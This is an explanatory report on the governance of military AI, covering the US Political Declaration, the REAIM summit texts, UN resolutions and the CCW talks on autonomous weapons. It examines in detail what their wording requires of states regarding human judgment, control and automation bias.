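# The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, the REAIM summits and the UN talks on military AI

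## What military AI covers and why it has its own diplomacy

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, whether it runs a payroll, plans supply convoys, sorts satellite photographs or steers a weapon. Since February 2023, states have discussed its governance in three settings. The United States drafted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and asked other governments to endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, has taken up the subject every year since 2024. So far these talks have produced only non-binding texts, and the United States has suspended its work on the Declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a survey of the forums.

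Talks on autonomous weapons are older, and they continue. They leave out most of what armed forces do with AI.

### From spare parts to targets

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), written for UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, surveys the military uses of AI. In logistics, software forecasts which spare parts a force will need and distributes them accordingly, as a civilian freight company's software would. In intelligence, machine learning searches satellite images, sensor data and communications traffic for patterns that a human analyst might miss. Decision-support systems give people assessments or recommendations but leave the formal decision to them. For example, an algorithm might identify high-value targets from battlefield data, or test mission plans within limits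 that human operators have set on area, time and civilian harm. In weapons, AI lets an uncrewed aircraft continue its task after losing contact with its operator.

The meaning of "military" varies by country. Some states use their armed forces for policing, border control and disaster relief, while others use them only for war, so the same image-recognition program could count as military in one country and civilian in another.

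Only a small part of this range meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the common definition, which is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If a treaty banned every such weapon, an army could still use software that listed a hundred buildings to bomb each day, provided that an officer approved each one. The ban would not cover the software, because the software does not engage targets, even if the officer spent only ten seconds on each building.

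Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered that use.

Better drafting of the definition would not obviously close the gap. According to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, while New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others think that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Both readings require the system itself to engage the target. There is some case for treating the software and the weapon together as an autonomous weapon when an officer approves everything, because that officer is arguably not intervening. But the equipment's legal status would then depend on how attentive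 the officer was, which no inspector could find out by examining the equipment.

Errors in one category can also cause errors in another. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe an intelligence system whose training data leave out places where carrying a gun is socially accepted, so it may mark ordinary people as threats. If a decision-support system uses those marks, a commander receives the mistake as a recommendation. A rule about weapons would apply only at the last step, if at all.

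### An officer and a proposed strike

Four terms recur in the diplomacy, and negotiators sometimes use them loosely. A single case is enough to separate them.

Software at a headquarters matches phone signals with drone footage and classifies a house as an enemy command post. It recommends a strike within ten minutes, and the officer on night duty approves it.

A limit on delegation is a rule that reserves a decision, or a named part of one, for a human being. For example, an army's orders might forbid any strike without an officer's approval, and the officer would comply by pressing a button. A tighter limit might require the officer to check footage of a house for civilians before seeing how the software had classified it. The second rule reserves a smaller part of the decision, but it is more demanding because it names a task the officer has to do.

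A person reviewing a strike proposed by software exercises human judgment when she assesses for herself whether to strike. She asks why the signals point to a particular house, considers who else may be living there, and could reach a different answer from the software's. She can do all of this and still have little power over the system, for example, if her refusal merely sends the proposal to another headquarters.

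Human control is the practical ability to direct, constrain and stop a system. A person has control of targeting software if they can confine it to one district, raise the level of certainty it needs before it proposes a target, or switch it off. They can have that control for months without thinking hard about a particular target, so neither control nor judgment guarantees the other. This is one reason most states in the autonomous weapons talks came to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that these states valued having both words because the two serve different functions.

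Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny. If the last forty proposals looked sound, the officer may approve the forty-first at a glance. She has followed the approval rule and her off-switch still works, but she has not used her judgment, and the log entry is the same as it would be after a careful review. Haste makes this worse. Klare writes that many participants at a UN meeting in June 2026 warned that AI speeds up combat decisions and so leaves less time for informed human judgment. Even if the officer has time, she may have little to scrutinise, because with many machine-learning models nobody can tell her why the system chose this house.

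### What the law of war already requires of her

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever equipment an army uses. The UN General Assembly affirmed in its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) that this law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI.

The most relevant duties are in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but many of its rules on attacks also bind states as customary law. Distinction requires commanders to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose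 means and methods that limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

So the officer must do what is feasible to verify that the house is a command post, and relying on a computer's identification may not be enough. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that software could combine data on blast radius, population density and timing to advise her on whether a strike would be proportionate. But she would have to weigh the number of civilians the bomb is expected to kill against the value of destroying the command post, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

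The law does not make clear how much of this work she may hand over. States in the autonomous weapons talks agreed years ago that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. But Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment, while the United States, Bruun and colleagues report, regards them as useful guidance on how to comply and not as existing legal requirements. If Austria is right, a new text on human judgment would mostly spell out a duty that armies already have. Under the US view, it would add a new requirement, so its legal form would matter much more.

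### Treaty, declaration, resolution

A treaty legally binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratification. These states are called parties, while a signatory has signed the treaty but may not yet have ratified it. A party must take a formal step to leave. For example, a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1981 treaty under which states hold the autonomous weapons talks, has to give notice and stays bound for at least a year afterwards.

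A political declaration creates no legal obligation, so the United States broke no law when it suspended its work on the Declaration. Governments endorse a declaration publicly, which is why they are usually called "endorsing states" and not "parties". Other governments, journalists and a state's own parliament can compare its conduct with what it endorsed, but a state that falls short risks little more than embarrassment. A declaration is easier to adopt than a treaty because no parliament has to ratify it and a government can accept language that its lawyers would fight over in a treaty. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, the non-binding approach gives militaries flexibility and implies that existing law is adequate. States that want a treaty disagree that existing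 law is adequate.

A General Assembly resolution is an act of a UN organ, and it can address states that voted against it. For the conduct of states, it is only a recommendation, even when strongly worded. In December 2025 the Assembly "demanded" human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The demand created no new legal duty for any state. Resolutions have more effect within the UN itself. In a paragraph of resolution 80/58 quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly decided to convene talks on military AI in Geneva and assigned UNODA to support them.

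Voting rules also differ. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Assembly decides by majority, so it can pass texts on military AI over the objections of the United States and Russia. Those objections matter less because the texts are not binding. Disarmament drafts go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly, so each resolution has two votes on two dates, which press reports often mix up.

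### Why the talks are separate

Diplomats first took up military AI through informal meetings on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). At the end of 2016, the CCW's parties set up a group of governmental experts to continue the talks. The group's mandate covers "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and China, Israel, Russia and the United States have insisted on keeping even the word "lethal". Software that recommends targets or sifts early-warning data has never fitted easily within that mandate.

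The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence. In 2025, the UN General Assembly also limited its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military uses. The civilian rules therefore did not cover a military program that proposes targets to an officer, and neither did the CCW, which deals with weapons. The Declaration, the REAIM summits and the Assembly's resolutions on military AI all covered systems of this kind.

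Just Security warns that this arrangement creates overlapping processes and leaves delegations too stretched to follow them all. It also reports that most states at the June 2026 meeting wanted a single UN process open to everyone.

### Timeline, February 2023 to December 2026

- 16 February 2023: the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, produces a Call to Action, and the United States presents its draft Political Declaration there.
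- 9 November 2023: the US State Department issues the text of the Declaration that other states go on to endorse.
- 10 September 2024: the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, produces a Blueprint for Action.
- 24 December 2024: the General Assembly adopts resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain.
- 5 June 2025: UN Secretary-General António Guterres publishes his first report on the subject.
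- 24 September 2025: South Korea convenes a Security Council debate on AI and uses it to launch the report of the Global Commission on REAIM, an independent expert body.
- 6 November 2025: the First Committee approves two drafts on military AI, one of them on nuclear command, with the United States and Russia opposed, as Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports.
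- 1 December 2025: the full Assembly adopts both, the general text (resolution 80/58) by 167 votes to 5 and the nuclear one by 118 to 9.
- February 2026: the third REAIM summit meets in A Coruña, five months late, and produces Pathways to Action.
- 15–17 June 2026: states hold the first UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva without the United States, and Kenya announces a fourth REAIM summit for April 2027.
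- 6 September 2026: The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the CCW's 128 parties have agreed on a document that could lead to rules on autonomous weapons.
- 22 October 2026: UNIDIR's planned launch date for a forum on military AI that brings in companies and researchers as well as states, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026).
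- 30 October 2026: the First Committee adopts a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour and a provision for a "structured dialogue", as Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports from the South Korean foreign ministry.
- 21 November 2026: the CCW's review conference extends the autonomous weapons talks to 2028 without a commitment to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).
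- December 2026: the full Assembly's turn to vote on the third resolution, if it keeps to the calendar of the first two, which it adopted in December 2024 and December 2025; the 171 votes of October are the committee's count.

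## The US-led Political Declaration: text, endorsing states and present status

The United States based the Political Declaration largely on its own military policy. In 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In January 2023 it updated Directive 3000.09, its internal rules on autonomy in weapons. Three weeks later, US officials went to The Hague with a draft that turned these principles and rules into twelve recommendations for every country. By late October no other government had publicly endorsed it, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. An official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the draft "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

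The United States revised the draft to win support. The version that other states later endorsed, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023, is two pages long. It contains an opening paragraph, ten measures lettered A to J, six commitments and a definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. This definition is broad enough that the ten measures apply to a payroll program as well as a missile.

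### Ten measures and six commitments

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a clause-by-clause commentary, is the most detailed guide to the text. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, and Chris Jenks is a senior law-of-war adviser to the US Army. Only Steene helped to develop the Declaration. They wrote partly to promote it, so the commentary is good evidence of what the American drafters meant but weaker evidence of how other states, such as Malawi or Austria, read it.

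Under Measure A, states should make sure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. Under Measure B, they should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" so that their forces use AI consistently with the states' obligations under international law. In a legal review, lawyers check whether the forces could lawfully use a new system. According to Steene and Jenks, other steps would also count, such as training in the law of war or a channel for reporting violations. Under Measure B, states should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, which goes beyond what the law requires.

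Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The American model is Directive 3000.09, under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Steene and Jenks point out that measure C does not cover use. A senior official might therefore approve a targeting program before it reached any headquarters, and measure C would not require anyone of that rank to look at the strikes the program later proposed.

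Measures E and G cover the use of AI. Under measure E, relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care. Under measure G, people who use AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand what a system can and cannot do, so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias. For the officer on night duty who receives a proposed strike on a house, measure G would mean a course on how the software matches phone signals with drone footage and where it tends to go wrong. It would not specify what she should do with the proposal. Steene and Jenks write that users and commanders "must" make context-informed judgments, but the duty in the text is only to train them. A government that trained its officers well and then gave them ten seconds per target could claim to have followed measure G, though it would find it harder to claim that they had exercised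 appropriate care under measure E.

Four measures deal with how engineers build and test systems:

- D: states should take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias.
- F: the state's own relevant defense personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.
- H: each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses".
- I: states should test safety, security and effectiveness within those uses and throughout a system's life, and should check that systems which go on learning have not lost critical safety features.

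Measure I depends on measure H, because testers need to know what a system is for before they can say whether it works. This suits a program that recognizes tanks, but it suits a general-purpose language model less well because staff officers will find uses for it that nobody specified.

Under Measure J, states should implement appropriate safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond when a system does not behave as intended, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it.

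All ten measures use "should", while the six commitments that follow use "will". Endorsing states will implement the measures; make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation; support other efforts towards lawful and responsible use; continue discussions with one another; refine the measures or add new ones; and promote them to the rest of the world. The first commitment is thus a promise to carry out all ten measures, although only a political one. The text sets no deadline, reporting format or review, and each government decides how much information it is appropriate to release.

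### What "appropriate", "relevant" and "unintended" do

Six of the ten measures use some form of the word "appropriate". Steene and Jenks defend the word because it allows testing and safeguards to be stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. Their example of a strong safeguard is the automatic self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle, which can react much faster than a person watching a screen. Software that forecasts demand for spare parts would not need an equivalent, so a text that covers both kinds of system needs a word that lets the standard vary.

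The Declaration does not say who decides what is appropriate. One army could test target-recognition software for six months in the terrain where it will fight, another could test the same software for a weekend on archive photographs, and both could call their testing appropriate. The second army would struggle to call its testing "rigorous", which measure I also requires, but no body exists to hear a complaint. A longer text could have set separate standards for different kinds of system, with stricter ones for targeting than for payroll, but the drafters chose one standard for all systems and left each state to adjust it.

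The word "relevant" limits which people measures E and F cover. In measure E, it means that a duty of care falls on those who develop, deploy or use a given system, not on everyone in uniform. It has a larger effect in measure F, where only a state's own "relevant defense personnel" need to be able to audit a system. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the drafters did not intend to require access for anyone outside the defense establishment. Measure F therefore does not require states to give access to a parliamentary committee, an allied government or the Red Cross.

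The measure on bias covers only "unintended" bias, and the commentary is fairly persuasive on this point, because some bias is deliberate. An army short of air defense officers might want its promotion software to favour them, or soldiers who speak a useful language. The drafters wrote "minimize" rather than "eliminate" because they thought elimination was unattainable.

Measure B refers to states' "respective" obligations, which differ because states have joined different treaties. The measure therefore creates no commitment to the First Additional Protocol for states that have not joined it.

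### The February draft and the November text

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists all twelve points of the draft. The table follows their order.

| Subject | Draft, February 2023 | Endorsed text, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | "Effective steps, such as legal reviews", so that states "only" use AI consistently with their obligations | B: "appropriate steps"; "only" is gone; adds the use of AI to protect civilians |
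| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement for all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No equivalent |
| Senior oversight | Officials oversee "all" high-consequence AI | C: officials oversee it "effectively and appropriately"; "all" is gone |
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | A: armed forces "adopt and implement these principles"; publicity moves to the commitments |
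| Care | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | E: appropriate care only |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimize unintended bias | D: "proactive steps" |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data, design procedures and documentation | F: adds transparency, but only to the state's own relevant defense personnel |
| Training | Users understand the system and "can make context-informed judgments" | G: same aim, with "appropriate" added; adds automation bias |
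| Defined uses | Explicit, well-defined uses | H: almost unchanged |
| Testing | Rigorous testing; a monitoring process for systems that keep learning | I: same testing; monitoring becomes one example of a process |
| Safeguards | States build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system | J: "appropriate safeguards", with these abilities as examples |
| Further talks | Continued discussions, including on exports of military AI | Discussions move to the commitments; no mention of exports |

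Some changes strengthened the text. The draft, whose opening appears in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), required compliance with humanitarian law in armed conflict. The endorsed version also requires that all military use of AI comply with applicable international law, which would include human rights law when soldiers police a border. It also adds a mention of automation bias.

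*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) counts the revised clause on auditing as a gain for accountability because it adds transparency. This is only partly right, because the endorsed text also rules out reading the clause to include outside auditors. The draft did not say who would do the auditing, so a campaigner could have argued that it included them.

The removal of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to assess. The phrase came from Pentagon policy, which requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment over the use of force. The draft extended it to all military AI. The phrase was vague, and a government could have satisfied it with very little, but it applied to how people develop, deploy and use a system. The endorsed text mentions judgment only as an aim of training, so a state can point to the training its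 officers received and need not show how much judgment they exercised.

The draft called for the ability to deactivate a system, but measure J mentions deactivation only as an example. Under the draft, the makers of a small attack drone that nobody can recall after launch should have given it some way to disengage. Under measure J, a state could answer that it limits the drone's range and flying time instead, and that these are appropriate safeguards for a weapon of that size. Those limits may be appropriate, but measure J no longer requires an off-switch.

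Only one of the deletions has a documented reason. Depp writes that many endorsing states did not want to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons, because they thought this would legitimize the weapons. Palayer and Bruun (2025) give the same explanation in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in SIPRI's 2025 yearbook, but they cite Depp, so the explanation rests on one analyst's account.

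None of the State Department's launch statement, the commentary by Steene and Jenks, and Depp's article explains the edits involving human judgment, exports and deactivation. Depp says that most of the edits came from haggling over individual words. "Human judgment" is an odd phrase to apply to a program that schedules truck repairs, some governments prefer the stronger word "control", and arms exporters had an obvious interest in the last point of the draft. One can guess at motives from this, but it is not evidence of what happened in the negotiations.

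Three of the six commitments still include continuing discussions and promoting the practices to others, so Depp is mistaken in writing that the revision abandoned this pledge. The revision did remove the instruction to discuss exports.

### Who endorsed it, and who did not

US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements in a speech in London on 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks put the number at 32 states, while CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* puts it at 31, probably because only one count includes the United States. On 13 November the U.S. State Department published a list of 45 governments besides its own. Vergun's Defense Department news item, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), gives a total of 47 by 22 November.

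DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (January 2024) reported that the endorsing states might meet within six months. It quoted Michael Horowitz, then a senior Pentagon policy official, who put the number of endorsing states at 51, including the United States. The total reached 53 by mid-March and 54 during the first meeting. The highest dated total is 58, which Palayer and Bruun cite from the State Department's list for the end of December 2024.

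Depp notes that more than half of the endorsing states are European. The rest include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. Ukraine, New Zealand, Bahrain and the Dominican Republic are not on the list of 13 November but had joined by March 2024. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the endorsers were not the "usual suspects" (*40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’*, 2024). That is fair geographically, but most of the large military powers among them are American allies, which would have coordinated with the Pentagon in any case.

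China has not endorsed the Declaration, although some web pages claim that it has. It is missing from the State Department's list, and Wang called it "notably absent" at the time in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join not China*. The confusion is understandable because China joined two other texts in 2023: the Call to Action, from the same summit as the US draft, and the Bletchley Declaration, a British-sponsored statement on general AI safety from the same month as the endorsed Political Declaration.

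Breaking Defense reported that Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority states had also not endorsed the declaration by March 2024. Depp also lists Israel, Pakistan and, more surprisingly, Norway, a NATO member, as non-endorsers. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only the United States, Britain and France had joined. Ukraine had endorsed the text, but its opponent Russia had not. Neither had Israel, whose Gospel system helps to designate targets.

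Depp argues that if only states that already agree with a norm endorse it, the norm reflects what they already do and changes little. He wanted American diplomats to concentrate on undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Only a handful more states endorsed the declaration between his article and the end of the year.

### One plenary and three working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary, a closed meeting, on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, an account by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the plenary, reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, some of them online. According to GovConExec, a trade publication, the countries were 46 of the 53 endorsing states and 14 observers that had not endorsed the text.

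The organizers wanted military officers and technical agencies to attend alongside diplomats. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were applying the principles. Pentagon staff presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, which is public guidance for people who build or buy AI systems. The State Department official told Breaking Defense that even the invitations had been useful, because each government had to work out which of its agencies was responsible for military AI.

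Much of the discussion was about bias. According to CISSM, participants worried that skewed data could lead a system to mistake noncombatants for fighters, with deadly results. Ted Lieu, a US congressman who was then co-chairing a task force on AI, told the meeting that algorithms "are not designed to seek the truth" but to return the most popular response. This description is loose and fits a chatbot better than a radar classifier. It is still relevant to measure G, which calls for users to understand the systems they use, because CISSM also reports that even the developers of the most advanced models cannot fully trace their outputs.

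The plenary set up three working groups. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) names Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as their chairs. Palayer and Bruun describe how the groups divided the measures:

- Assurance took defined uses, testing, safeguards against errors and the ability of humans to override a system (measures H, I and J).
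- Accountability took the training of personnel and their access to clear, auditable documentation (F and G).
- Oversight took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias (B, C and D).

Human override is slightly stronger than anything in measure J, so the assurance group could have restored part of what the revision had removed. The groups planned to share technical knowledge and good practice and to develop standards, and the fifth commitment allowed endorsing states to add new measures. The United States hoped for a plenary every year, hosted by other endorsing states, with smaller workshops and wargames in between. The next plenary was due in 2025.

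Endorsing states also presented the work at a United Nations side event in October 2024, three months before the US administration changed. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* described the Declaration as a "concrete path" to implementing responsible behaviour.

### Suspended, without a formal withdrawal

Just Security reported in July 2026 that the United States "has suspended its efforts" on the Declaration. The outlet had used firmer language in February, when *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* said that the process "stopped" with the change of administration in 2025 and referred to the Declaration's "discontinuance". The article mentions only one plenary, which suggests that the meeting planned for 2025 never took place.

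A separate source suggests, less directly, that capacity-building work under the Declaration has ended. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn described this work as "previously done" and proposed that the REAIM summits take over some of it. Horowitz had promoted the Declaration from inside the Pentagon, so he was well placed to notice the change. He and Kahn do not say when the work stopped or who gave the order.

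None of these accounts reports a formal withdrawal. The Declaration has no procedure for one, and a government that has lost interest can stop holding meetings instead. In a statement to a UN disarmament meeting on 27 October 2025, the United States (2025) still claimed to set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", and called efforts to control AI through global bodies counterproductive. An administration could hold both positions and continue to endorse the Declaration, since its measures call for states to regulate their own forces. The suspension would be harder to reconcile with the fourth commitment, under which endorsing states "will" pursue continued discussions with one another.

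The other endorsing states made the same promise, and the text does not make their talks depend on the United States. It gives Washington no special role and creates no secretariat that Washington could close. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal had already chaired the working groups, and any of them could invite the rest to a second plenary. They would have to do without the State Department organizers and Pentagon technical staff who did much of the work for the first.

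## The REAIM summits: three outcome documents and who endorsed them

The United States presented its draft Declaration in February 2023 at a summit that the Netherlands and South Korea had organised. The two governments wanted states to discuss military AI more broadly than the talks on autonomous weapons allowed, according to *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

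Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the conference to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The two-day conference instead covered military AI in general and produced a text with no legal force. Foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra presented this as a beginning, and in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) he promised that his country would remain a driving force behind efforts to conclude international agreements.

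### Ministers, researchers and exhibitors

The summit in The Hague drew about 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society groups. It included workshops, an academic forum, a student hub and a space where companies showed their products. The Seoul summit of September 2024 followed the same pattern, with a round table for ministers and officials from more than 90 states and 47 breakout sessions. Korean companies also gave demonstrations in a hotel lobby, which South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) helped them promote their products to visitors from around the world.

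There is good reason to invite companies, because they write the software that proposes targets and decide what the officer on duty sees on her screen. Diplomats who want her to have time to think need to know what engineers can build. But the companies also want to sell the software, and the hosts were open about their own interest in buying it. REAIM was never a campaign to keep AI out of armed forces. Kajsa Ollongren, then the Dutch defence minister, told the first summit that AI would make military operations simpler and more efficient, speed up decisions, protect Dutch troops and limit casualties.

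The hosts reportedly did not invite Russia to The Hague, although the Dutch government's account of the summit does not mention this. China attended the summits in both The Hague and Seoul.

### The Call to Action, 2023

The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points. In the first 16, the endorsers mostly acknowledge, recognise or affirm things, and the call itself is in the last nine.

In point 6, the main promise about people, the endorsers say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use AI. Responsibility concerns who answers for a strike afterwards, so an army could keep this promise by recording the name of the officer who approved the strike on the house, even if she took ten seconds and never looked at the drone footage.

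Point 12 comes closer to her problem. It stresses "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" and asks readers to bear in mind that people have limited time and capacity, which implies that an overseer may be too busy to oversee. It does not specify what should follow, such as a cap on the number of proposals one officer may handle in an hour. Under point 13, personnel who use AI should understand its characteristics and the consequences of its limitations, including biased data.

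The text does not contain the words "judgment", "control" or "weapon". It mentions international law several times but never humanitarian law by name.

States are asked for very little:

- to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI (point 19);
- to build knowledge through research, training and exchanges of good practice, with companies and academics involved (point 18);
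- to continue the discussion with all these groups (point 17).

A government could satisfy point 19 by publishing a strategy with almost any content. According to point 8, an armed force that adopts AI too slowly may find itself at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. Endorsing the text required little of governments, which probably helps to explain how the United States and China could both accept it.

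Hoekstra got two quick responses, a United States initiative on norms and a South Korean offer to organise the next summit, and he thanked both countries in his closing remarks (*Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023).

### The Blueprint for Action, 2024

South Korea wanted the second text to be more practical. Its foreign ministry describes the Blueprint as a roadmap for norms that defines responsible use as complying with international law, holding humans responsible and accountable, making AI reliable and trustworthy, maintaining appropriate human involvement, and making AI easier to explain. Digital Watch's *Global AI military blueprint receives support, but China declines* reports that the Blueprint also calls for risk assessments.

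The Blueprint's most important addition is human involvement. AL24 News' *REAIM summit declaration calls for maintaining ‘Human Control’ over military AI* quotes the main sentence: "appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained" when states develop, deploy and use military AI, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement" and control. The Blueprint therefore contains both of the words missing from the Call to Action.

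The sentence is still easy to satisfy. The word "appropriate" appears twice, so each state decides how much involvement is enough, as it does under the US Declaration. The phrase "measures that relate to" judgment is even looser, because a training course would count. Nothing in the sentence entitles an officer to more time for each proposed strike.

Still, the United States endorsed the Blueprint, ten months after the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was dropped from the final text of its own Declaration. The endorsement shows that it could accept "judgment" and even "control" in a non-binding text on military AI, at least when "appropriate" appeared nearby. This is weak evidence against the guess that American lawyers had insisted on the deletion.

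The drafters also added two points that were not in the first text. One is the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to NDTV's *South Korea Summit Announces 'Blueprint' For Using AI In The Military*. The other is a passage that keeps key decisions on nuclear use with humans, as The Manila Times (2024) reported.

In the closing remarks, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) called the Blueprint a foundation and promised to turn principles into concrete actions. Four months later, RSIS argued that the text would achieve little unless countries committed resources to carrying it out.

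### The Pathways to Action, 2026

Spain set out to make the principles practical. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" in *Summit 2026*, and the text that REAIM (2026) produced in A Coruña is the most detailed of the three. The first seven of its 28 numbered paragraphs give background and end by inviting states, companies, academics and others to take the actions listed in the other 21.

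Paragraph 12, the main one on human judgment, covers the kind of software this officer uses. Decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The appropriate amount and kind of human involvement depend on the operational context, the function, the technology, the risks and benefits, and "human factors such as training and fatigue". These factors make the standard more useful than the word "appropriate" alone. If the officer is at the end of a twelve-hour night shift and has never used the program before, her superiors have two named reasons to give her more help or fewer proposals, though the text does not specify how much more or how many fewer.

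Several of the national recommendations would change what happens at a headquarters if an army took them seriously:

- Operators and people in the chain of command should have a structured period of training and familiarisation before a system enters operational use (paragraph 13).
- States should link each system to the defined uses for which they have tested and validated it (15).
- They should keep audit trails and documentation, with ways of reporting incidents (18).
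- They should set procedures that ensure accountability for decisions, through doctrine, rules of engagement and the design of systems and interfaces (19).
- They should consider digital forensics and clear processes for reviews and investigations after an operation (20).
- Each state should name a focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer (21).

Interface design may matter most for judgment, because it determines whether the officer sees the drone footage before or after the software's classification of the house. Paragraph 19 gives an endorsing state a reason to ask for the footage to come first, though no paragraph requires it. Paragraph 27 invites companies to work on interface design.

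The wording varies in strength. The endorsers invite everyone to "ensure" that states and individuals remain accountable, including for omissions, and to "conduct" legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons. They only "emphasise" that decision-support systems should not replace judgment, "encourage" clear chains of command and "consider" risk assessments. These verbs are weaker because a state can emphasise something without doing it. The wording on accountability after a bad strike is therefore firmer than the wording on judgment before it, as it was in the Call to Action.

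States should also consider voluntary steps to build trust with one another, where these are consistent with national security. They could share their methods for legal review, hold joint table-top exercises, visit one another's facilities or arrange crisis communications. States use similar confidence-building measures for conventional forces. Another new element is a warning that advances in AI, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", may outpace testing.

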